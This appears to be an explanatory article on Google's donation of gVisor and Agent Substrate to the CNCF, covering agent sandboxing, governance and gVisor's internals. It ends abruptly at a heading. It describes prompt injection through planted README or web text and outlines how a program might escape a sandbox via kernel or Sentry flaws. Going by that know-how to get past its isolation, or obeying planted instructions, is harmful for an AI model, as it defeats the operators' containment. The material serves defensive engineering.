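# Google's donation of Agent Substrate and gVisor to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation

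## What it takes to run an AI agent's code safely

On 5 November 2026, Google announced it was donating two open-source projects, gVisor and Agent Substrate, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). The CNCF is a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation and also hosts Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. gVisor isolates untrusted programs from the machine they run on, and Agent Substrate runs large numbers of AI agents in that kind of isolation. Google published the announcement, *Sandboxing Untrusted AI Agents at Scale* (2026), during the KubeCon North America conference in Salt Lake City. Bradstock (2026), a Google vice president, named OpenRL as a third donated project the same day in *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF*.

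### One turn of a coding agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code or calling tools, and receives the results. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows this request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program sends the model a prompt containing the request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of the current folder. The model responds by requesting a command that prints the README. The agent program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which may request another command. The turn ends when the model returns a message for the user instead. Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

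*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the model answers over the network from a remote service while the tools run locally, often in containers. Coding agents commonly get a separate container for each request, so that jobs don't interfere with one another and each keeps its own files and running programs. gVisor and Agent Substrate deal with the machine that runs the tools, while the model may be on another company's servers.

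One reason to treat the command as untrusted, even though the user asked for the work, is that the model writes it moments before it runs, often with no person reading it first. Xu Wang, a co-founder of the isolation project Kata Containers, told the OpenInfra Foundation's publication Superuser that he cannot guarantee the safety of code a model writes, so he encloses it, much as a cloud provider encloses a stranger's program. The model may also make mistakes. CNCF's *Why sandboxing your agent is not enough* (2026) gives deleted family photos and altered critical files as examples of what an unconfined agent can do unasked.

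Outsiders can also steer the model through prompt injection, by planting instructions in material it will read, such as a web page or a file in the project. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this works because a language model receives a single run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. A sentence hidden in the README reaches the model by the same route as the programmer's request. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by keeping commands and data apart. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the same way, and recommends fixed limits on what the surrounding system can do.

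An agent can run hostile code even when its commands are sensible. If it installs a popular package that an attacker has tampered with, it may run the attacker's code, and a better-behaved model would have installed the same package. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists malicious software packages and compromised build scripts among the dangers that isolation should contain.

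### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and the network. To open a file, a program must make a system call, which is a request for the kernel to do the work and return the result. Printing a README takes separate calls to open the file, read it and write the text to the screen.

A container is a packaged program with its own view of files and processes. On Linux, the kernel creates that view and limits the memory and processor time the container may use. Containers on a machine normally share the host's kernel. *Open-sourcing gVisor, a sandboxed container runtime* (Lacasse, 2018) points out that a program in a traditional container makes its system calls directly to the host kernel, just as an ordinary program does. The kernel therefore handles requests from the program it is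 supposed to confine. gVisor's developers describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". If the kernel mishandles a request, a hostile program may be able to use the flaw to gain control of the kernel, and with it the limits on every container on the machine.

Administrators can reduce the kernel's exposure with a filter that blocks some system calls. Lacasse points out that it is hard to know in advance which calls an application will need, and that a filter helps little when the flaw is in a call the application does need. Predicting the calls is even harder for an agent, because nobody can list beforehand the programs it will run.

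Such flaws turn up regularly. Google Cloud's *gVisor*, a post from 2020, discusses one that an employee of Palo Alto Networks found while auditing a new Linux release. It allowed a container escape, in which an unauthorised user gets from the container into the host system. *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* (Whittaker, 2026) reports a more recent flaw, in the part of Linux that passes messages between programs on the same machine. A program with no special rights inside a container could use it to take full control of the host. Linux developers fixed the flaw on 6 August, but Ubuntu, one of the most common versions of Linux, still listed two of its releases as vulnerable on 23 September, a day after the security firm DepthFirst published a working exploit. Whittaker found no confirmed attacks, but operators who ran strangers' code in ordinary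 containers on those releases were exposed during those weeks.

A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer inside a real one, called the host. It has its own kernel, which handles system calls from the program running in it. A program called a hypervisor uses the processor's hardware to separate the virtual machine from the host, so an attacker who takes over the inner kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but resource-heavy, because each one needs memory set aside in advance and has to boot a full kernel.

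A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine meant to reduce that overhead by leaving out most of the parts that imitate a full computer. Kata Containers, Xu Wang's project, runs containers inside microVMs. gVisor competes with microVMs, and its *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* argues that they still hold a lot of memory while idle and start slowly compared with ordinary containers. Hardware separation can also fail. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* reported a bug that exposed the host's memory to a virtual machine in live sandboxes at the cloud company Vercel.

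gVisor stands between containers and virtual machines, as its maintainers Perot and Chen (2026), in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF*, describe it: it gives each sandboxed program a kernel of its own, as a virtual machine does, but that kernel runs as an ordinary program on the host and can take up and release memory as a container would.

### Kubernetes, pods and the control plane

A programmer with one agent can set up a sandbox by hand, but a company with thousands of users needs many machines and software to distribute the work among them. For containers, that software is usually Kubernetes, which Google introduced twelve years ago. The smallest unit Kubernetes schedules is the pod, which holds one or more containers. An operator declares which pods should exist, and the control plane records this, picks a machine for each pod, and keeps the record up to date. A database called etcd stores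 the record, and requests to read or change it go through the API server.

Before a new pod can do useful work, Kubernetes must therefore create a record for it, choose a machine, assign a network address and start the containers. *Running Agents on Kubernetes with Agent Sandbox* (Kubernetes, 2026) puts the delay at about a second, which hardly matters for a web service that runs for weeks.

The obvious design is to give each agent its own pod. The developers of kagent, a framework for running agents on Kubernetes, at first ran all their agents in one shared program. They explain in CNCF's *Is a Pod the Right Deployment Unit for an AI Agent?* why they moved each agent into its own pod. Every agent then had its own isolation and identity, existing network rules applied to it without changes, and the logs showed which agent had done what. They later found that keeping a pod running for every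 agent that might be needed was wasteful, because an agent might work for a few seconds or minutes and then sit idle.

### Idle agents

Google estimates that an agent working interactively with a user can be idle for 90 to 95% of the session, while the model responds, an outside service answers or somebody reviews the work. A waiting agent uses no processor time, but the operator cannot simply stop the container, because its memory and disk hold the state of the job. That state may include a copy of the code with edits not yet saved to the project, and a language interpreter with data loaded.

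According to Google, this leaves an operator with two poor choices. It can keep the pod running so that the agent responds quickly, but then it pays for idle machines around the clock, which Google calls unsustainable at ten thousand active users. Or it can shut the container down and rebuild it at the next request, which means copying the code again, reinstalling packages and refilling memory. Google says this takes more than 20 seconds. If the pod itself starts in about one second, as the Kubernetes project says, nearly all of that wait must come from restoring the agent's working state.

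Google gives no measurement for its figure of 90 to 95%, which it presents as what an agent "can" spend. Independent timings vary widely. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model's work took 71 to 98% of run time, depending on the benchmark and the model. *AgentLens* (2026) compared several frameworks for building agents and found that waiting for the model took about 47% of run time in Agno and 78% in Swarm. The lowest share comes from *AgentCgroup* (2026), where coding tasks spent 40 to 45% of their time on the model. Starting the container and the agent took another 31 to 48%, which lends some support to Google's complaint about slow starts.

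None of these three breakdowns includes time spent waiting on a person, which probably explains most of the gap. If a programmer goes to lunch before reading the agent's changes, the idle share of the session keeps rising until they return. The Kubernetes project also describes agents that sit idle for hours between tasks.

The difference affects the cost of running agents. If each agent is idle 90 to 95% of the time, 10 to 20 agents could in principle share the space of one, provided that no two needed it at once and switching took no time or resources. If each is idle 47% of the time, only about two could. Google's figure is therefore plausible for agents that work alongside people, but much less plausible for agents that work through a queue of tasks unattended.

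### Too many pods at once

Unattended agents pose a different problem because they may need thousands of sandboxes at once. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it according to how well each attempt went. Benchmark suites also give a model many tasks, to measure its performance. In both cases the agent's code is untrusted, so each attempt runs in its own sandbox.

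Google warns that if every sandbox is a full pod, Kubernetes has to create and destroy thousands of short-lived pods every minute. The constant changes overwhelm etcd and saturate the API server, and the cluster can run out of network addresses. Adding machines to run the pods would help little, because the bottleneck is the record-keeping. *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) had already argued in May that Kubernetes suits thousands of long-running services, whereas agents produce millions of tool calls that each last less than a second.

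The exact ceiling is harder to determine. Royal and Hockin report in the same post that Google's managed Kubernetes service can hand out 300 sandboxes per second in one cluster by using pods it created in advance. Requests then don't have to wait for a new pod, but the control plane still has to create replacements. Agent Substrate goes further by reusing pods, moving agents on and off a set that is already running.

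### Three meanings of "sandbox"

The word "sandbox" has three meanings in the announcements. In lower case, it means an isolated environment that limits what a program can do to the machine and network around it. gVisor and Kata Containers both provide sandboxes of this kind.

The CNCF Sandbox is the foundation's entry level for new projects and is unrelated to code isolation. CNCF's project page, *Agent Substrate* (2026), describes projects at this level as experimental and not yet widely tested in production. Incubating projects have a small number of successful production users, and Graduated projects are stable and widely used. The Sandbox description suits Agent Substrate, which Google first presented in May 2026, better than it suits gVisor, which has been public since 2018 and is used by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

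Agent Sandbox is software from the Kubernetes project that gives each agent its own pod, with a stable identity and storage that survives restarts. *Introducing Agent Sandbox* (Royal, 2025) presented it a year before the donation. According to its home page (Kubernetes, *Agent Sandbox*), it manages the pods and leaves isolation to a separate tool, such as Kata Containers or gVisor (a CNCF Sandbox project).

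## What Google donated, on what terms and why

The CNCF had already accepted all three projects when Google announced the donation on 5 November 2026. The dates below come from Google and the CNCF, except those for gVisor, which come from Perot and Chen's post of 2 October.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May | Google presents Agent Substrate for the first time |
| 7 September | Google applies to the CNCF on gVisor's behalf |
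| 22 September | The CNCF reviews gVisor's application |
| 28 September | The CNCF accepts gVisor |
| 2 October | gVisor's developers announce the donation |
| 5 November | Google announces the donation of gVisor, Agent Substrate and OpenRL |
| 9–12 November | KubeCon North America takes place in Salt Lake City |

Google's November posts are less precise about dates. Bradstock wrote that the CNCF had accepted all three projects "last month", which would be October, but gVisor's developers give the date as 28 September. Bradstock may have counted from 2 October, when the news became public. In its other post of 5 November, Google placed the donation "this week at KubeCon", but the conference ran from 9 to 12 November, according to CNCF's *Isolation. Security. Scale* (2026).

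### How the CNCF admits a project

The CNCF's Technical Oversight Committee decides which projects to admit. It has eleven voting members with two-year terms, according to an unofficial overview, *CNCF Technical Oversight Committee (TOC) Governance*. *Sandbox*, CNCF's guide for applicants, describes the procedure as it stood in November 2024. Applicants filled in a public form on GitHub, a code-hosting site, where the committee, an advisory group for the subject and anyone else could ask questions. Committee members studied each application individually, then discussed it in a closed session. These sessions took place about every two months, and the committee tried to get through seven to ten applications each time. It could approve a project, decline it, ask for more information, refer it to an advisory group, or postpone it until it was more mature.

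gVisor passed quickly, with fifteen days from application to review and six more to acceptance. The date for Agent Substrate is harder to establish. Its application has the number 523 and gVisor's has 521, so it reached the CNCF after gVisor's, and Perot and Chen were already linking to it on 2 October. If the committee still met every two months, the session after 22 September would have fallen in late November, too late for Google's announcement. The committee therefore probably discussed both projects on 22 September, and may have confirmed Agent Substrate in October, as Bradstock's wording suggests. OpenRL's date rests on Bradstock's "last month" alone.

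The CNCF's guide illustrates postponement with a hypothetical project that is less than six months old and hard to separate from its sponsor's main product. Agent Substrate looked rather like that in September. Royal and Hockin had first shown it publicly less than four months earlier, and in August its README still described it as in early development and not ready for production. Google was also preparing a product, and on 5 November it made version 1.0 generally available in its managed Kubernetes service. However, according to Agent Substrate's website, the software runs on any cluster with a recent version of Kubernetes, so nobody needs Google's cloud to use it. The committee approved the project, but it deliberates in private, so outsiders don't know how it weighed these points.

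The CNCF's approval is weak evidence that gVisor withstands attack or that Agent Substrate wakes agents as fast as Google states. The procedure in the guide includes no security audit or performance test, and committee members rely on the application form and their own knowledge of the field.

One committee member had a stake in the result. Lin Sun is head of open source at Solo.io, whose developers work on kagent, an agent framework that now runs on Agent Substrate. Sun heard about Agent Substrate at a conference in Minneapolis, and wrote on the CNCF blog in July that her first step was to discuss with her team how to combine it with kagent. The guide has no rule for members in this position, and the sessions are closed, so outsiders cannot tell whether she took part or stepped aside. However, her interest was public two months before the application, and she would have had one of eleven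 votes.

### What changes hands

Google donated the gVisor project, including its name and trademarks. gVisor's governance rules describe the project as a "series" of LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company that keeps each project in a legally separate unit. Agent Substrate has its own series. The foundation's trademark policy now applies to both projects.

gVisor's licence is the same as before. Google released the code in 2018 under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone, including competitors, copy, change and sell it. Apache 2.0 does not cover trademarks, however, so as long as Google owned the name, it could decide who might market a product as gVisor. A company that fell out with Google could have taken the code but would have had to call it something else. Google gives up that control by transferring the trademark.

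Google's engineers will also continue to work on gVisor. Perot and Chen, who work on it at Google, write that the company would have little reason to abandon its isolation technology just as demand for it is rising. They expect the donation to speed up gVisor's growth both inside and outside Google. Their argument is sensible, but it is a forecast by two employees, and they don't promise how many engineers Google will pay for or for how long.

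Google's internal test systems could previously block a proposed change to gVisor, so an outside developer's work might fail on machines that only Google controlled. Perot and Chen announced that those systems would no longer be able to block changes, and that building and testing would move to two commercial services, GitHub Actions and Buildkite.

### Who decides in gVisor

Perot and Chen planned to reduce Google's control in two stages. In the first few weeks, a group of maintainers, who can approve changes and merge them into the official code, would take over running the project. Developers from other companies would join them. Over the following months, the code would move out of Google's GitHub account, and the project would adopt voting by organisation so that Google could no longer decide alone.

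By late November gVisor had done some of this out of order. It had entered the CNCF Sandbox and written governance rules that included voting by organisation, but the first outside maintainers, due within weeks, had not arrived. Google was still linking to gVisor's code under its own account on 5 November. InfoQ's *Google Donates Agent Substrate and gVisor to the CNCF* (2026) described the donation as placing the projects under vendor-neutral governance. gVisor's written rules fit that description, but according to the same rules, every active maintainer works for a single organisation, which can only be Google, so the voting system has no practical effect yet.

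Under the rules, each employer has one vote, however many maintainers it employs, and each independent maintainer has one. These votes cover changes to the rules, the choice and removal of maintainers, the project's direction, and official statements. For reviewing code, merging it and publishing releases, the project instead uses "lazy consensus", in which work goes ahead unless somebody objects, and any maintainer may approve any change. Google's engineers would therefore keep most of their influence over the code for as long as they do most of the work.

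The tie-breaking rule also favours an organisation that employs many maintainers. If the organisations split evenly, the side with more individual maintainers wins. If Modal, a cloud company that uses gVisor, became the second organisation with maintainers, a dispute with Google would be tied one to one, and Google would win because it had more maintainers. Google would lose the power to decide alone if Tines, an automation company, also joined, because the two newcomers could outvote it two to one. With a fourth organisation, Google would need one ally to force a tie, which it would win if its side had more maintainers.

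Google's employees will also choose the first maintainers from outside the company. A candidate needs a nomination from an existing maintainer and a majority of votes, and normally must have taken part in the project for at least six months. Developers at companies that have worked on gVisor for years could meet the six-month requirement immediately. Between two comparable candidates, the maintainers should prefer the one whose employer has fewer seats.

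CNCF's *Implementing Org-Balanced Voting* draws on 71 projects at the foundation's two higher levels, and reports that voting by organisation was the strongest predictor of whether a project kept maintainers from several organisations. This is a correlation, and the projects that agreed to share votes may have been those in which several companies already had a serious interest. The CNCF also cautions that the rule cannot by itself bring in maintainers from other organisations.

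Still, gVisor's voting rules go further than the CNCF requires. The CNCF suggests voting by organisation for Incubating projects and requires it only for Graduated ones. gVisor also chose the stricter of the two versions that the CNCF recommends. The other allows up to two votes per organisation. Projects that allowed six votes per organisation still ended up with one company in charge.

All of gVisor's maintainers currently work for Google, so the security response team drawn from them must too. The team handles reports of flaws in gVisor, fixes the flaws before making them public, and may choose to warn some users in advance. Until its membership changes, a rival cloud company that sells gVisor sandboxes depends on Google employees for early warning.

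### Agent Substrate and OpenRL

Agent Substrate's code is already in its own GitHub account, a step gVisor had not yet taken when Google announced the donation. Agent Substrate has a separate governance file, and gVisor's voting rules do not apply to it. The CNCF also does not require entry-level projects to vote by organisation. Developers can join a public meeting every Thursday and discussion channels that the CNCF hosts.

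In August, the README warned contributors that the project was very young and that its developers might not review or merge work outside their immediate goals. At this stage, whoever sets those goals has more influence over the project than any formal vote would give them. The README also said that Agent Substrate was not an officially supported Google product and that Google's programme of rewards for finding security flaws in open-source software did not cover it. Less than three months later, Google was offering Agent Substrate to paying customers.

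OpenRL received much less attention and is missing from the title of Google's technical post. Le Fil IA's *Google fait don d'Agent Substrate et de gVisor à la CNCF* (2026) describes OpenRL as Google's open-source project for orchestrating reinforcement learning. AI agents write that site's articles, so it is a weak source, but the description fits the other two donations. gVisor isolates the code that each training attempt runs, Agent Substrate manages the agents, and OpenRL coordinates large-scale training.

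### Why gVisor's developers wanted a neutral owner

Perot and Chen base their argument on the list of companies that use gVisor. Some, such as Google, Ant Group, OpenAI and Anthropic, are large technology companies with the staff to adapt it to their needs. Others, such as Modal and Tines, are startups whose business needs exactly what gVisor does. The list doesn't include hobbyists or ordinary companies that want a cheap sandbox they can use without modification. Few cloud providers sell a sandbox based on gVisor. Perot and Chen attribute these gaps to several causes and expect neutral ownership to help with all of them, but it seems likely to help with some much more than others.

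Their first complaint is that security auditors and regulators often equate virtualisation with security. gVisor doesn't require virtualisation, so a company that relies on it may fail to meet an auditor's requirements, whatever gVisor's security record. The donation changes neither gVisor's design nor those requirements. At most, the CNCF can provide a neutral place to argue that application kernels like gVisor deserve their own category. Perot and Chen hope the security industry will adopt the term "application kernel", which would probably take years. In the meantime, auditors who check gVisor's level at the CNCF will see it listed as "experimental".

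gVisor also has a reputation for being slow. Google, Ant Group and Modal run it on Linux kernels with private patches that make it much faster. Other users have the standard kernel, on which programs that read and write a lot of data often slow down, and newcomers get a poor first impression. gVisor's developers offered such patches to Linux. According to Perot and Chen, the kernel's maintainers turned them down because gVisor belonged entirely to Google.

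If that was the real objection, the donation resolves it. But the account comes from the side whose patches failed, and kernel maintainers have other reasons to be careful, since they must maintain for years any code they accept. A sceptical maintainer could also point out that everyone who can merge changes into gVisor still works for one company. The Linux Foundation supports both the CNCF and work on the kernel, but the kernel's maintainers decide what goes in, and the CNCF has no say. Whether they now accept the patches will be a clear test of Perot and Chen's explanation.

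Perot and Chen argue that few rival clouds sell computing that runs on gVisor, probably because they see a risk in depending on a project that Google controls. They reach this conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations. They write that nearly all large technology companies use gVisor internally, but only Google, DigitalOcean and Modal sell general-purpose computing that runs on it. They reject low demand and high running costs as reasons, because user reports show that many people install gVisor themselves on other companies' clouds, and they consider it cheap to run.

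Neutral ownership could do more to fix that problem than any of the others, provided that Google really does give up control. But Google's ownership may not be the only reason competitors have held back. It evidently did not put off DigitalOcean, which competes with Google and offered gVisor while Google still owned it. DigitalOcean's *gVisor Container Runtime Sandbox* explains that its App Platform, a service for running customers' applications, uses gVisor and does not support some system calls. This incomplete compatibility may have put off some competitors. Others have invested in alternatives. Amazon, for example, developed its own microVM, Firecracker, and has less reason to sell a second technology for the same purpose.

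The last group of reasons concerns uses with little commercial value to Google. gVisor could let Linux programs run on a Mac, or give desktop Linux users stronger protection from the applications they install. The developers have begun work on desktop use by writing a replacement for bubblewrap, a common isolation tool. Perot and Chen say that such work is hard to prioritise under corporate ownership. Under the CNCF, nobody needs Google's approval to set other priorities, but the work still needs contributors. The CNCF offers its projects services from marketing to legal help, which would be useful to any volunteers who join.

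### The companies that promised to help

According to Perot and Chen's post, Modal, Tines and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group have committed to joining gVisor's maintainers for the long term, while OpenAI, Tencent and NVIDIA will continue their existing contributions.

Only the first commitment affects who controls gVisor. If Ant Group, Modal and Tines all supply maintainers, they will have three of the four votes and can overrule Google when they agree, but as of late November none of them had an active maintainer. The promise from OpenAI, Tencent and NVIDIA doesn't change who has control, because anyone could propose changes before the donation and still can.

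Those three were already heavy users of gVisor, and two of them run it with private kernel patches, so they have good reasons to help maintain it. Their participation would make the project less dependent on Google, but it would not by itself show that a neutral owner attracts companies that had stayed away. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft, Google's largest rivals in cloud computing, is among the six.

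### Google's own interest

Google also has commercial reasons for the donation. It sells computing that runs on gVisor, and it made Agent Substrate generally available to paying customers on the day it announced the donation. Customers may be more willing to build on Agent Substrate if they can later move their agents to another provider, and some of them will pay Google to run it. If the Linux maintainers accept the kernel patches, Google may no longer have to maintain private versions of them. Maintainers outside Google would share the remaining work.

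These interests are compatible with the developers' reasons. Google gains if auditors accept gVisor and more companies use it, which Perot and Chen say they want too. Google's interests could conflict with the developers' aims if the other maintainers wanted a feature that made it easier for customers to leave Google's cloud, or if Google needed engineers for its paid service more than for the shared code. Once other organisations have maintainers, the voting rules offer some protection in the first case, but they cannot make Google assign people to the project.

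Perot and Chen, like Bradstock, point to Kubernetes as the model. Google's donation of Kubernetes led to the creation of the CNCF, and Kubernetes became the industry standard. Google now sells a managed version of it, as do its rivals. Kubernetes shows that a company can give software away and still do good business with it, but its success was exceptional, so it is a poor guide to what most donations achieve.

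More recently, in 2025, Google gave its Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, to the Linux Foundation. The Letter Two's *Linux Foundation Takes Charge of AGNTCY to Build the Open Internet* (2025) reported that the foundation soon afterwards took over AGNTCY, a project backed by Cisco and others that helps agents find and message one another. On 12 November 2026, a week after Google's announcement, LeMagIT's *IA agentique : les sandbox de Nvidia et de Google rejoignent la CNCF* (2026) reported that Nvidia's OpenShell, which also provides sandboxes for agents, was joining the CNCF too.

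## How gVisor separates a program from the machine

gVisor's application kernel is called the Sentry. It answers a sandboxed program's system calls in place of the host's kernel, and the host gives it few rights of its own.

### The parts of a sandbox

An operator starts a gVisor container with runsc, a single command that packages all the other parts (gVisor, 2019). Docker and Kubernetes can use runsc in place of their usual tool for starting containers, so the operator only has to change a setting and can leave the container's contents as they are. Setting up the sandbox's network requires administrator rights, but runsc drops them before any untrusted code runs.

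The Sentry reimplements Linux from scratch in the programming language Go, including memory management, file systems, processes and networking. Linux is written in C, where a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory that belongs to something else. Go is memory-safe, meaning it prevents most such mistakes or catches them as they happen. gVisor's *Security Model* also requires developers to keep any code that bypasses Go's checks in files whose names end in "unsafe.go", where reviewers can find it, and forbids them from linking in code written in C. These measures don't prevent logic errors, such as a forgotten permission check.

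The Sentry can handle some requests without the host. For example, when a program requests its own process number, the Sentry returns it from its own table. Other requests require the host's help. When one sandboxed program waits for data from another, the Sentry may call the host to put a thread to sleep until the data arrives. But the Sentry makes its own call and never forwards the program's call. If the Sentry lacks a Linux feature, the program cannot use it.

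Each container has its own Gofer, a separate process that manages the container's files. All containers in a sandbox share one Sentry, the inner kernel, and gVisor's developers advise operators to run different customers' work in different sandboxes.

### How gVisor catches a system call

The Sentry can handle a system call only if something stops the host from handling it first. gVisor does this with interchangeable components called platforms. gVisor's *Platform Portability* (2020) lists three jobs for a platform: creating areas of memory for programs, running the programs in them, and returning control to gVisor at certain moments, such as when a program makes a system call.

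The default platform since mid-2023 is Systrap. It relies on seccomp, the Linux feature behind the filters that block some of a container's system calls. Systrap gives the kernel seccomp rules that redirect calls instead. Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, describes the sequence:

1. The sandboxed program makes a system call.
2. The host's kernel checks the rules and, instead of carrying out the call, sends a signal to the program's thread.
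3. The signal starts a short piece of gVisor code inside the program's own process, which writes the request into memory shared with the Sentry.
4. The Sentry carries out the request and the program continues with the result.

The signal takes time, so Systrap has a shortcut on x86-64 processors. Compiled programs often make a system call with two adjacent instructions, a five-byte one that loads the call's number and a two-byte one that makes the call. Together they are just long enough to hold a jump, so gVisor overwrites them with a jump to its own code. Later calls from the same place then reach the Sentry without a signal. A hostile program gains nothing by avoiding this pair of instructions, because the seccomp rules still apply to it.

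The other supported platform, KVM, uses the processor's virtualisation hardware through Linux's KVM feature. The Sentry receives the program's calls much as the inner kernel of a virtual machine would, but gVisor doesn't emulate any hardware devices. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM on physical machines and Systrap inside virtual machines, where most cloud customers work. Operators can switch platforms without changing their containers, but the two depend on different parts of the host's kernel, so a flaw in one part may expose only the sandboxes that use it.

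### Opening a file

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example prints the project's README, which is in a folder that the operator has shared with the container. Programs refer to an open file or folder by a number called a file descriptor. In gVisor's default configuration, the README passes through these steps:

| Step | Code that handles it | What reaches the host's kernel |
|---|---|---|
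| Before the program starts, the Gofer sets up a view of the container's files and gives the Sentry a descriptor for each shared folder | Gofer | Calls that create the view and pass on the descriptors |
| The program asks to open the README | Systrap | A call that the kernel redirects and does not carry out |
| The Sentry looks up the path in its own record of the files | Sentry | Requests for details the Sentry has not already stored |
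| The Sentry opens the file | Sentry | A call to open the file, starting from the shared folder's descriptor |
| The program asks to read the file | Systrap, then the Sentry | A call to read from the file, with arguments the Sentry chose |

Before 2023 the Gofer did more of this work. gVisor's developers (2023) trace that design to Google's internal systems, where sandboxed programs needed files from remote storage. Opening those files required secret keys, which the developers kept in a separate process because an attacker might take over the Sentry. The public version of gVisor used the same design even though its files were normally on the same machine. The Sentry had to send the Gofer a message for every file operation, and the rules on the Sentry's own host calls could forbid it to open anything.

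The messages slowed programs down, so in June 2023 the developers made directfs the default. This feature lets the Sentry open files itself. The Gofer still decides which folders the sandbox gets, but it no longer handles each request. The developers had to loosen the Sentry's seccomp rules to allow the host call that opens files, provided the call does not follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other paths. Without that condition, a link planted in the project could lead to a password file on the host. The Sentry also received the Gofer's privileges, including the right to override ordinary file permissions.

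The announcement's conclusion that directfs bypasses the Gofer "without compromising security" is too strong. According to the same post, gVisor now depends less on its system call rules and more on Linux's own separation of file systems. gVisor's current guide, *Filesystem*, states that turning directfs off increases security but reduces speed. One engineering principle on the *Security Model* page, that the Sentry may not open new files, holds only when directfs is off.

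Dangerzone uses gVisor when it converts suspicious documents into safe ones. According to the project's *Commit graph* (2024), gVisor developer Etienne Perot turned directfs off there because the tool didn't need the speed. Another developer turned it back on in October 2024, after Dangerzone failed with it off on Tails, a security-focused version of Linux. The project turned it off again in November. An agent that runs strangers' code has a similar reason to keep directfs off, but it probably opens far more files, so doing so would slow it down more.

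The container's root file system holds its installed software. By default, gVisor stores changes to this file system in a separate layer and leaves the original files unchanged. This default does not cover shared folders, so if the agent edits the README in the operator's folder, the file on the host changes.

### Making a network connection

When the agent downloads a web page, it uses Netstack, the Sentry's own network stack, which divides data into packets and keeps track of connections. Before the program runs, gVisor copies the container's network addresses and routes into the Sentry and gives the Sentry one socket, or network endpoint, that can send and receive complete packets.

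| Step | Code that handles it | What reaches the host's kernel |
|---|---|---|
| The program asks for a socket of its own | Netstack, in the Sentry | Only the redirected call |
| The program asks to connect to the web server | Netstack, which chooses a route and builds the opening packet | Only the redirected call |
| The packet leaves the sandbox | Sentry | A call to write the finished packet to the socket that gVisor prepared |
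| The packet travels towards the server | Host's kernel | The packet itself, which the kernel handles under its own routing and firewall rules |
| The server's reply arrives | Netstack, which matches it to the connection and completes the exchange | A call to read the packet |

The program gets a working connection without ever having a socket on the host. The Sentry cannot open one for it, because the Sentry's rules forbid the host's "connect" call. Reading and writing packets takes three or fewer different host calls (gVisor, 2020). Traffic between programs in the same container does not reach the host's network because, according to gVisor's *Networking*, the loopback device that carries it exists only inside the sandbox.

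No step in this sequence checks whether the agent should contact that server. Netstack builds a packet for whatever address the program gives it. The *Security Model* page advises operators who want to limit destinations to use network rules on the container, outside gVisor.

Operators can also bypass Netstack with a faster setting called host networking. gVisor's *Networking Guide* warns that this reduces security and isolation. In this mode, gVisor loosens the Sentry's seccomp rules so that the Sentry can create sockets on the host.

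### Two barriers

gVisor's security argument is about attacks on the host's kernel through system calls. In its simplest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The Sentry answers all of a program's system calls and passes none of them to the host.
2. A program that wants to make host calls of its own choosing must therefore take over the Sentry first.
3. An attacker who controls the Sentry can make only the host calls that its seccomp rules allow.
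4. The Sentry and Linux share no code, so a flaw in one is unlikely to exist in the other.

An attacker normally needs two flaws to take over the host, one in the Sentry and another in the small part of Linux that the Sentry can reach.

The argument is sound for the attack it describes, but gVisor's developers overstate it slightly when they write that an attacker must "simultaneously exploit" both kernels. An attacker can exploit them one after the other, first using a flaw in the Sentry to get in, then remaining there while looking for a way through the host calls still available.

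Some attacks might work without compromising the Sentry. The *Security Model* page says that a program can cause host calls indirectly, as happened when the Sentry read the README from the host. The program cannot choose the exact arguments to those calls, which rules out most known techniques, but it can choose which files to read, in what order and from how many threads. It could therefore exploit a flaw in Linux that required nothing more.

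The second barrier also depends on the kernel it protects. Perot (2024), in *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*, explains that gVisor compiles a set of rules when the Sentry starts and loads them into the host's kernel, which checks each of the Sentry's calls against them. A rule can apply to a call's arguments as well as its name, and gVisor uses this to let the Sentry open files but not follow links. gVisor's developers consider this kind of filter inadequate as the main protection for an ordinary container. It works better here because the Sentry is one known program, so its developers can list the calls it needs.

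### How many calls

gVisor generates tables of the calls it implements from its source code. The x86-64 table lists 350 Linux system calls, of which the Sentry implements 274 fully or in part. The ARM64 table has 250 of 294. "In part" can mean very little. A program may ask for some of its memory to stay in place, for example, and the Sentry accepts the request without doing anything about it.

The missing calls cause fewer problems than one would expect from their number. gVisor's *Applications* explains that most of them are alternatives to calls gVisor supports, and that programming languages usually switch to whichever version works. Developers also continue to expand the Sentry. In September 2026, gVisor's *Blog* announced that gVisor could run systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux machines, after developers added several major kernel interfaces. Each addition lets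 gVisor run more software, but also gives attackers more code in the Sentry to search for flaws.

The number of host calls that the Sentry may make is less certain. gVisor's documentation gives no total, and *package config*, the code that defines the permitted calls, builds the list from the operator's settings. A personal blog, *a tour of the gvisor front*, puts the number at about 68. If that is right, the Sentry can use roughly a fifth of the calls in the x86-64 table. Blocking the other four-fifths doesn't necessarily remove four-fifths of the danger, because calls differ greatly in how much kernel code they expose. The ioctl call, for instance, covers a huge range of requests to devices, and gVisor needs complicated rules to control it.

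### Where the argument stops

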